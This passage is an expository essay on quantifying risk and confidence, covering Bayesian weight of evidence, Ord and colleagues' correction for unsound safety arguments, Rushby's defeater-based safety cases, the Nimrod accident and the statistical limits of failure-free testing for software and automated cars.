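Bayesian statisticians revise their degrees of belief as evidence comes in, and some of them, including Dennis Lindley and Anthony O'Hagan, see no need to rate the support for a probability separately. On this view, if the analyst doubts that the door will be shut, she should allow for that in her probability, as she did above. Flage and colleagues sum up this position as "probability is perfect". Its supporters accept that people may find it hard to state their probabilities, but think the remedy is better methods of questioning them.

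The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) takes a similar view. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, experts can put a number on any well-defined question if they have some relevant evidence, and should adjust the number if they feel it is too precise.

A coin shows what a single number can leave out. Nadia and Paul each give a 50 percent probability that a bent coin will land heads on the next toss. Nadia has never seen anyone toss it, and she considers every long-run frequency of heads equally likely. Paul began in the same position but has since watched 198 tosses, of which 99 were heads. From that starting point, the rules of probability give the chance of heads on the next toss as

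(heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2),

which is 1/2 for Nadia and 100/200 for Paul. They then watch ten more tosses together and see eight heads. Nadia's probability rises to 9/12, or 75 percent. Paul's rises to 108/210, which is still only about 51 percent.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes used the word "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds to the weight. Before the ten tosses, Nadia's and Paul's probabilities were equal, but Paul's had far more weight. Lindley suggested showing this by writing Nadia's as 1/2 and Paul's as 100/200.

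A Bayesian can reasonably reply that probability theory can already represent this difference. Nadia spreads her belief over every possible frequency of heads, while Paul concentrates his near one half. If they report those distributions, as Kaplan and Garrick recommend, a reader can work out how new tosses will change each person's belief.

But Paul's distribution also depends on the assumption that the coin has stayed the same throughout. If somebody swapped it after the 198th toss, his long record concerns a different coin and he will change his mind too slowly. He could allow for a swap in his calculation if he thought of it and had some idea how likely it was. The Bayesian reply is therefore convincing for doubts that the analyst can name and roughly measure. For other doubts, a sentence about the evidence is more honest than another made-up number. The analyst's reader needs that sentence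 too, though Flage and colleagues concede that probability alone may be enough when the assessor and the decision maker are the same person.

### Probability intervals

An analyst with little evidence can also give a range of probabilities. Flage and colleagues consider a quantity that must be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, about which the analyst knows very little. She might say that the probability of a 3 is between 0.2 and 0.5. This means that she is more confident of a 3 than of drawing a particular ball at random from an urn of five, and less confident than if the urn held two, but is not willing to be more precise.

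An interval is most useful when experts agree about part of a problem. Suppose the warehouse engineers accept the analyst's calculation, but their estimates of how often the door is open range from 1 to 10 percent of the time. They can still agree that the probability of a spreading fire is between about 1 in 16,800 and 1 in 6,900 a year. A single figure would hide their disagreement about how often the door is open, which determines whether the warehouse passes.

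However, the analyst now has to choose two numbers instead of one, and both may be arbitrary. Flage and colleagues report from experience that assessors need a lot of training to think this way, and that many wonder what they gain from it. The owner may wonder too, because an interval that contains the limit does not tell him whether to open the warehouse. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lets experts choose between a probability, a distribution and bounds on a probability. Flage and colleagues recommend that analysts with poor knowledge still give an exact probability, describe that knowledge, and add an interval only where their information supports a particular one.

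In one example Aven gives in a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), an analyst judges a scenario to be less than 1 percent likely, says the evidence is relatively weak, and then sets out that evidence and any key assumptions a reader might question.

In *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, Thekdi and Aven (2025) showed risk analysts a set of statements describing risk, derived from several common approaches. They asked which statements the analysts most preferred and which they found most informative, trustworthy and justified. The statements that did best went beyond pure probabilities to include judgements about uncertainty and strength of knowledge. This is some support for Aven's approach, although he is its best-known advocate and co-wrote the survey. The survey also measured only analysts' opinions. To find out whether these statements lead to better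 decisions, researchers would have to describe the same risk to decision makers in different forms and compare their choices.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any estimate may be wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility in the probability itself. They write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", so A no longer stands for an event in the plant. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound (¬A), which means that

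P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's own argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is unsound, and that the catastrophe would then have a probability of one in a thousand. The result is

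(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

The correction matters only for very low probabilities. With the same two guesses, an estimate of 10 percent would hardly change. According to Ord and colleagues, an unsound argument about an ordinary risk is as likely to exaggerate the risk as to understate it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher, so an unsound argument is more likely to understate the risk. Even if a report concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, it shows only that P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, is zero.

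### How often arguments are wrong

To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues look at how often scientists and hospital staff make mistakes. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, give the wrong dose about 1 to 2 percent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

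Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

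These rates are only a rough guide to a particular safety report. Many of the errors in the journals were too small to affect a conclusion, while a serious flaw may never lead to a retraction. "Unsound" must also mean the same thing in P(¬A) and P(X|¬A). If it includes rounding errors, P(¬A) may be as high as 11 percent, but P(X|¬A) should then be low, because most rounding errors do not make anything more dangerous. Combining the high rate of small errors with the high danger from a fundamental flaw would be a mistake.

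### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", which could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

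Their argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, which is more than a million times the risk estimate. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw in the argument, when the collider had already been running for five years. They noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected argument gave an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger.

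The fears about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva concerned black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Replacing this figure with zero would make no practical difference in the formula, because the possibility that the argument is unsound far outweighs it.

Ord and colleagues therefore work backwards from the risk people might accept. The destruction of the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, P(X|¬A) multiplied by P(¬A) must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being unsound, P(X|¬A) would have to be below 0.15 percent. They chose these numbers for illustration, but could find no plausible combination that met the limit without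 substantial further argument. They concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the report.

### The objection that P(X|¬A) is a guess

Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give P(X|¬A). The objection is serious, because the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on it. With a reported risk of one in a billion and one chance in a thousand that the argument is unsound, the results are as follows:

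| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues do consider that they may be mistaken. If there is a 90 percent chance that readers should take the report's figure at face value, and a 10 percent chance that one in a million is right, the overall estimate is still about one in 10 million. But this does not answer the objection, because the one-in-a-million figure already depends on the guess.

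*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger accident with the risks of AI, defends using rough and disputed probabilities on the grounds that people who have to choose have nothing better. Doing nothing is also a choice. These are good reasons to make a guess, but they do not make one guess better than another.

The formula is more useful as a test of the original report. Someone who takes "one in a billion" at face value must believe that the catastrophe would remain extremely unlikely even if the argument were unsound. In the table, that means a probability well below one in a million. Sometimes there is good reason to believe this. If a proof that dropping a pencil is harmless turned out to be flawed, a disaster would still be extremely unlikely, because nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could destroy the world. Ord and colleagues add that not dropping it seems just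 as likely to cause a disaster. A new kind of reactor contains enough energy to do harm, so the same confidence about it would need a separate argument.

An analyst can also reduce the problem without settling the value of P(X|¬A), by finding a second argument for the same conclusion. Suppose the estimate of one in a billion holds if either argument is sound, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. With P(X|¬A) still at one in a thousand, the corrected estimate falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Halving the chance that both arguments are unsound would halve the risk from that possibility, whatever value a reader gives to P(X|¬A).

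The safety analysis for the Geneva collider had this form. Its arguments were that a tiny black hole would decay at once, that a stable one could be especially dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which seems unlikely, and that any kind able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments can share a flaw, just as pumps can share a cause of failure. If one flaw in ten undermines both arguments in the example above, the estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the report.

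## Safety arguments and the search for what would defeat them

Reviewers can find flaws in a safety argument more easily if engineers have written out every step, as they do in a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the British practice to a 1970s committee, which complained that fixed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. A safety case requires the operator to identify the hazards, choose the safeguards and explain why they are adequate. Rushby proposes a very strict standard for deciding whether that explanation is good enough, and critics doubt that anyone can meet it.

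### From evidence to a top claim

A factory press has a ram that comes down hard enough to cut sheet metal. A beam of light crosses the front of the press, and the control software should stop the ram whenever an operator's hand breaks the beam. The manufacturer's engineer wants to conclude that the press is safe for the operators in a particular factory, which is the top claim of her safety case.

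She cannot observe safety directly, so she divides the top claim into subclaims, one for each hazard. One subclaim is that the ram will stop before it reaches a hand. To support it, she needs further subclaims: that the software has passed adequate tests, that the factory has installed the software that was tested, and that the brake works quickly enough. She supports these with evidence, such as the test results, an account of how the testers chose their tests, the record of software versions and measurements of the brake.

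Rushby judges the bottom steps of an argument, which rest on evidence, differently from the steps above them. Evidence can only make a claim more or less credible, so a reviewer has to decide whether it is strong enough for the rest of the argument to rely on that claim. Rushby wants the steps above to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim they support must be true. Suppose a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds. If its three parts work one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the system meets the limit, provided that passing signals between them takes no more than 1 millisecond in total. But it does not follow that an aeroplane is safe if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe.

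Most writers on safety cases require only that the subclaims strongly suggest the claim. Rushby objects that this leaves a gap that a defeater may fill. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses Michael Holloway's example of a father who wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The father argues that Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. All of this could be true even if Tim shows off when he has a passenger.

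### Tom Grabit's mother

In the strict sense, a justification is indefeasible if it has no defeaters. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson described a difficulty with this definition in 1969. A witness sees a man who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book, and believes that Tom stole it. She does not know that Tom's mother has been saying that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. If the witness knew what the mother had said, she would no longer be justified in thinking that Tom was the thief, so the mother's statement is a defeater. But the mother has dementia. Tom is not away, he has no twin, and he did steal the book.

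It would be odd if a confused woman's remark, made out of the witness's hearing, stopped the witness from knowing what she saw. Philosophers therefore amended the definition to allow defeaters as long as each is itself defeated. But then somebody has to check whether the defeater's defeater is also defeated (perhaps the doctor mixed up two patients), and there is no obvious place to stop.

Rushby leaves this puzzle to the philosophers. For his purposes, the reviewers need to be confident that they could answer any objection anyone can think of. For example, if a former tester says that the laboratory used old software, an engineer who has already compared the version records can show that the tester is wrong. Rushby expects a finished case to contain most such answers, so that reviewers can quickly dismiss frivolous objections.

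Rushby also leaves truth out of the standard, because reviewers can examine the engineer's reasons but cannot look up whether the press is safe. He mentions Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that truth is whatever endless investigation would lead people to believe, which Russell criticised for confusing truth with how people discover it. Without a truth condition, the press could crush someone's hand even if its safety case met Rushby's standard.

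### Worthless evidence and incomplete evidence

Suppose the engineer presents 500 successful tests. One reviewer says she should have run 5,000. Another says the factory has since installed a newer version of the software.

Rushby calls a shortage of tests a "graduated" defeater. All testing is incomplete, but engineers can control how large the gap is by running more tests or adding another kind of evidence. He calls the change of software a "noetic" defeater, meaning that a flaw or omission undermines the whole basis of the evidence. If the factory is running different software, the 500 tests are not evidence about it, and more tests of the old software would not help. The same is true if the testers had no reliable way to tell a pass from a failure. Engineers should keep graduated defeaters within acceptable limits, but they have to eliminate noetic ones, either by finding more evidence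 or by claiming less.

It can be hard to tell which of the two a reviewer has found. If the testers worked in a dim laboratory and the press stands beside a factory window, the reviewer could say that they ran too few tests or that they tested in the wrong conditions. The reviewer can ask whether more tests of the same kind would settle the matter. Another 5,000 tests in the dim laboratory would not show how the sensor performs in sunlight, so this objection is noetic.

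Reviewers can also sort objections by what they attack, using terms from the study of argument. A rebutting defeater, such as an injury already caused by a press of this model, contradicts the claim itself. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on whether the claim follows from the reasons for it. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the reasons themselves, as when a reviewer finds that the clock used to time the brake was slow.

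### How much one piece of evidence adds

If a reviewer asks the engineer how sure she is that the software will stop the ram, her answer may say little about the tests, because she may have been nearly as sure before she ran them. To find out what the tests added, Rushby compares P(E|C), the probability of getting the evidence E if the claim C is true, with P(E|¬C), the probability of getting it if the claim is false. He uses a formula by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

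[P(E|C) − P(E|¬C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|¬C)].

The result is close to 1 if the evidence would be very unlikely unless the claim were true. It is close to 0 if the evidence is about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim.

Let the claim be that the software stops the ram whenever a hand breaks the beam. The testers break the beam 500 times, at random points in the ram's travel, and the ram stops every time. If the claim is true, this result is almost certain, apart from a 1 percent chance that the test equipment records a failure by mistake. If the software has a fault, the engineer thinks there is an 11 percent chance that 500 tests would miss it. The measure is

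(0.99 − 0.11) / (0.99 + 0.11) = 0.8.

She also has a second piece of evidence. The press checks itself whenever someone switches it on, and the check has never found a problem. But it only confirms that the lamp and the sensor have power, so a press with faulty software would nearly always pass. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97, the measure is

(0.99 − 0.97) / (0.99 + 0.97) ≈ 0.01.

If she was 95 percent sure of the claim at the start, the 500 tests alone would raise her confidence to 99.4 percent, and the switch-on check alone would raise it only to 95.1 percent. She could truthfully write "95 percent confident" beside the switch-on check, and a careless reader would think her confidence came from the check.

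Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with invented figures where it is easy to confuse the strength of the evidence with the probability of the conclusion. Correct software passes its tests 98.53 percent of the time and incorrect software 33.07 percent of the time, so the measure of how strongly a pass supports correctness is only about 0.5. They still calculate a 99.49 percent probability that software which passes is correct, because they assumed before testing that it very probably was. They then require a specification that is easier to test against, and incorrect software passes only 13.33 percent of the time. This raises the measure to about 0.76, but the probability that the software is correct rises only to 99.85 percent.

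Rushby admits that engineers will find it hard to give credible values for these probabilities and will usually rely on judgement, but he thinks working through examples improves that judgement. At the least, an engineer who uses the formula has to ask how likely the same results would be if she were wrong.

An engineer can also use the idea to choose what evidence to collect next. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given only the first piece, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. After 500 successful tests, another 500 successes of the same kind would be expected, so they would add little. A mathematical analysis of the program's code would add more, because it could reveal faults that the tests were unlikely to trigger.

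They also warn against confusing what engineers measured with what they want to know. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to put armour on its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to support armouring the fuselage. Abraham Wald realised that the figures came only from planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so he advised putting the armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

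### Can anyone list every defeater?

The obvious objection to Rushby's standard is that nobody can think of everything. In practice, an argument meets the standard if reviewers cannot imagine anything that would change their minds, so it can pass even when an unknown unknown would defeat it.

Rushby answers that engineers can address the worry with an explicit claim. The engineer argues that the press is safe because she has dealt with every hazard on her list. This argument is deductive only if the list is complete, so she adds "the list is complete" as a subclaim and supports it with evidence. She might cite the method she used to find hazards, how carefully her team applied it, and how well it has worked before. Rushby insists that "this is not a trick", because in a looser argument the engineer could leave the assumption unstated and nobody would have to defend it.

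This mostly moves the doubt elsewhere, and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure suggests that some of it remains. A careful team using a well-known method is likely to produce tidy records whether or not it has missed a hazard. If the probability of such records is 0.9 when the list is complete and 0.8 when it is not, the measure is only about 0.06. The method's past performance could be better evidence. If engineers had used it on 40 similar presses and later found that they had missed a serious hazard on two of them, the reviewers would have a rough error rate and some idea of the kinds of hazard missed, although they would know only about those that had since come to light.

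Moving the doubt is still worthwhile, because reviewers can now question a specific claim. The gain is greatest for familiar technology with a long history. Rushby accepts that his approach requires engineers to be able to know and list the range of possibilities. He thinks they can do this for a conventional airliner, but he is less sure about a self-driving car on a busy road or software produced by machine learning. He suggests gathering some of the evidence for these systems while they are running.

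A safety case can also fail because the requirements are wrong, even if the evidence shows that the system meets them. Rushby says that, as far as anyone knows, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 Max crashes met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. More tests against those requirements would not have revealed the problem. He attributes the crashes to a badly run process and says that a properly structured case should let reviewers detect such failures. His explanation is plausible for the 737 Max, where he thinks Boeing ignored established practice, but it would be less convincing for a hazard that surprised everyone.

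### Confidence in the whole argument

A reviewer who accepts a safety case may still want to know how much confidence it deserves. A numerical estimate could be used in the formula from Ord and colleagues, which requires the probability that an argument is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same calculation in their 2025 report, with confidence in the safety case as an input. An estimate might also help a developer decide where to save money. The aviation industry's software guidelines list 71 objectives for the most critical software but only 26 for software at a much lower level, and Rushby would like to know how much confidence is lost by dropping the other 45.

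Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve techniques for calculating such a number. The techniques start with an analyst's confidence in the evidence and combine the values step by step up to the top claim. Five use Bayesian networks, diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six use other mathematical theories of evidence that represent doubt separately from disbelief, and one uses weighted averages. The researchers who proposed the techniques mostly tried them on a single example and got a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reused those examples where they could, changed the inputs and looked for implausible answers. They list counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Rushby overstates the finding by describing it as covering all twelve.

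Averaging confidence across subclaims can make an unsupported claim look well supported. Suppose a claim needs all 20 of its subclaims to be true, and an engineer is 95 percent confident in 19 of them but only 5 percent confident in the last. The average is 90.5 percent, although the claim is almost certainly unsupported. The average also depends on how the engineer divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent. If she splits the first into ten smaller ones, each still at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent without any new evidence.

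Another counterexample concerns the completeness of a hazard list. In one technique, an analyst who is 99.9 percent confident that the list is complete gets 90.0 percent confidence that the system is safe. If her confidence in the list drops to 0.01 percent, meaning she is almost certain that she has missed a hazard, the result is still 86.4 percent.

Graydon and Holloway say that proponents of these quantitative techniques need controlled experiments or historical studies before regulators use the techniques to approve a critical system. They do not claim that the techniques can never work.

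### The December 2025 method

Rushby and the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield have developed the standard of indefeasibility into Assurance 2.0, a method for building and reviewing cases. Reviewers calculate confidence only after they have tried to defeat the argument and checked that it is logically sound. In earlier versions, reviewers multiplied the confidence in the subclaims or added up the doubts, but Bloomfield and Rushby now advise against this in most situations. Both calculations gave very low results for large arguments, and an engineer could raise the result by deleting some of the evidence.

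In the December 2025 method, the formula depends on how the subclaims support the claim. Suppose an engineer has three subclaims and is 90, 85 and 80 percent confident in them. Bloomfield and Rushby give these results, among others:

| How the subclaims support the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| All three must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | at least 55% |
| All three must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
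| Each covers a separate part of the problem, and the parts matter equally | 85% |
| One of them removes every concern that the others remove | 90% |
| Each removes concerns about the same problem, independently of the others | 99.7% |

The last formula multiplies the doubts (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003), which leaves 99.7 percent confidence. It suits a claim that engineers have checked in several unrelated ways. But the table also shows that the result depends heavily on choosing the right row, which the engineer does by judgement.

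The new method handles the hazard list much better. The engineer multiplies her confidence in the rest of the step by her confidence that the list is complete, so 0.01 percent confidence in the list brings the result down to 0.009 percent. The method handles the weak subclaim among twenty less well, because the formula for separate parts of a problem still gives a high average. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would have rejected the argument before calculating anything, since nobody would accept a subclaim that is only 5 percent likely. That is reasonable at 5 percent, but a reviewer might accept a subclaim that is 60 percent likely, and the average would then be about 93 percent. The engineer would notice the weakness only by looking at the separate values.

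They dismiss the example of splitting one subclaim into ten as contrived, because an argument over separate hazards usually has natural divisions. They add that an engineer should have less confidence in a tenth of a test programme than in the whole. That is sensible advice, but it means the engineer has to correct for a weakness in the formula.

In their own illustration, extra evidence also seems, oddly, to lower confidence. An engineer is 95 percent confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code (code that should never run), and 90 percent confident from a separate analysis. If the two methods are independent, her combined confidence is 99.5 percent. If she is only 90 percent sure that they are independent and adequate, the calculation multiplies 99.5 percent by 90 percent and gives about 89.5 percent, which is lower than the 95 percent she had from testing alone. The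 result makes sense only as a lower limit, because it leaves out any confidence the tests would provide if the two methods were not independent.

The method therefore answers some of the criticism, partly through better arithmetic and partly by relying on reviewers to remove bad arguments first. It does not meet the demand for validation, because Bloomfield and Rushby offer no experiment or historical study. They present the numbers as a supplement to review, for comparing arguments and finding weak points, which seems a fair limit.

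Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, label claims as true, false or uncertain instead of using percentages. They label a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict, or if the engineers can safely assume it and have a way to enforce or check the assumption. In their example, a program finds as many cracks in photographs as human experts find in the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real structure, and nobody has strong evidence about whether they would, so the claim that the program is as good as a physical inspection is uncertain. The method makes it hard for averaging to hide a serious doubt, but it treats small and large doubts alike. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested it on real cases.

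### How a safety case can produce false assurance

Rushby says the main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. He cites a 2011 paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who worries that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is. For example, an engineer who wants to show that the press is safe may keep testing what happens when a hand breaks the beam, while someone looking for ways it could hurt an operator might try reaching around the beam.

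Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander describe a related problem, "probative blindness", in which safety work makes people more confident than its findings about the actual danger justify. This can happen even when the evidence is chosen without bias. If a team holds a hazard meeting that would have ended in approval whatever the state of the press, the approval has a Kemeny-Oppenheim measure of zero. But the minutes still go into the safety case, where they may give the next reader false assurance.

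The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. So they treated the safety case as paperwork confirming it. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

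The Nimrod's designers finished their work decades before anyone wrote the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers should ideally develop the case alongside the system, because a case can only set out reasons for safety that are already present in the design. A team that starts late has to discover those reasons and may find that some do not exist, but it may not look very hard if it already believes the aircraft is safe.

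### Does looking for defeaters help?

Rushby thinks the best protection against confirmation bias is to have several reviewers with different points of view challenge the safety case. They ask "what if this happens?" or "what if that is not true?", and the engineers record each challenge and its answer. Finding a flaw then counts as success for the reviewer. This should also help with probative blindness, because a reviewer can ask whether any given activity could have revealed a problem.

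There is little direct evidence that systematically recording defeaters works. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the practice is new and needs further evaluation. They cite Millet and colleagues, who report success on real systems with a related method called eliminative argumentation. Engineers using this method start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. The report is encouraging, but engineers who had missed a hazard would probably also report success until an accident revealed it.

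Rushby wrote in 2020 that no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure that investigators attributed to software assured at the highest level of the industry's guidelines. This record is evidence that the system of standards, reviews and regulators works as a whole, but we cannot tell from it how much of the success came from looking for defeaters.

The Nimrod case is evidence against relying on independent review alone. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the safety case, supported approval despite the unfinished work. An independent reviewer may still lack the time to read the case properly, or may share the belief that an aircraft with such a long history must be safe.

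Researchers could test the method more directly by planting flaws in several safety cases, asking some reviewers to look for defeaters and others to review the cases as usual, and counting how many flaws each group found. Even this would measure only how well reviewers find flaws that the researchers could think of.

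## What a record without failures can justify

In the factory press example, the ram stopped in all 500 tests. Someone who knew nothing else about the press could use that record to put an upper limit on how often the ram fails to stop. The limit is about 1 failure in 167 demands, which is poor protection for an operator's hand.

### The rule of three

Let q be the probability that the ram fails to stop on any one demand. If the tests are independent, the ram will stop in all n of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the value of q at which an unbroken run would have only a 5 percent chance, solve

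(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A short record can therefore rule out only high failure rates. For example, the Space Shuttle's successful flights before the Challenger accident were too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

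The 95 percent is easy to misread. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, it means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It does not mean that the press has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit. Suppose that 99 out of 100 presses from this maker fail once in 100 demands and the rest never fail. A press that fails once in 100 demands has a 0.66 percent chance of passing 500 tests, so the probability that a press which passed is one of the good ones is

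0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0066) ≈ 0.61.

### Another n hours

The factory's owner may care more about whether the press will get through its next period of use. We can estimate this with the rule for the bent coin. If every value of q was equally plausible before testing, then after n successes the probability that the next m demands will all succeed is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). For 500 more demands after 500 successes, that is 501/1,001, or about 50 percent.

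Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the same result for software that runs continuously. They assume that the program fails at a constant rate and that every rate was equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and only a 9 percent chance of running for another 10,000. These chances are low because a program with quite a high failure rate could have the same record. A program that fails once every 1,000 hours on average still has a 37 percent chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing.

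Littlewood and Strigini admit that their assumption of initial ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers always know something about a program before they test it. They argue that representing ignorance differently would not close the gap of several orders of magnitude between what testing can show and what some systems require.

### A billion hours

The requirement they had in mind comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They calculate that a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement is not excessive. But a billion hours is just under 115,000 years, and that much testing without a failure would give only an even chance of another billion hours without one. By the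 rule of three, it would take three billion failure-free hours to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA, also in 1993. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers with ten copies would expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

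Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones are harder to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed faults one at a time, and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed from one program would take 340,000 years.

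Testing works better for systems that act rarely, if testers can run each demand quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls from over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second to 16 days for one that receives one a month. They doubt that many real systems meet these conditions. Testing can also support less ambitious claims. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure.

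### Miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer would need

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. If one person died on the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

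A developer who wanted to show that the cars are better than human drivers would need far more miles. If the cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths per mile, the developer would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating an improvement at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If they cause 5 percent fewer, it would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the reported human rate.

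The human benchmark is also uncertain, because drivers do not report every crash and their death rate changes over time. The rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. If it falls during testing, cars that matched human drivers at the start might be worse than them by the end.

### What engineers knew before the test

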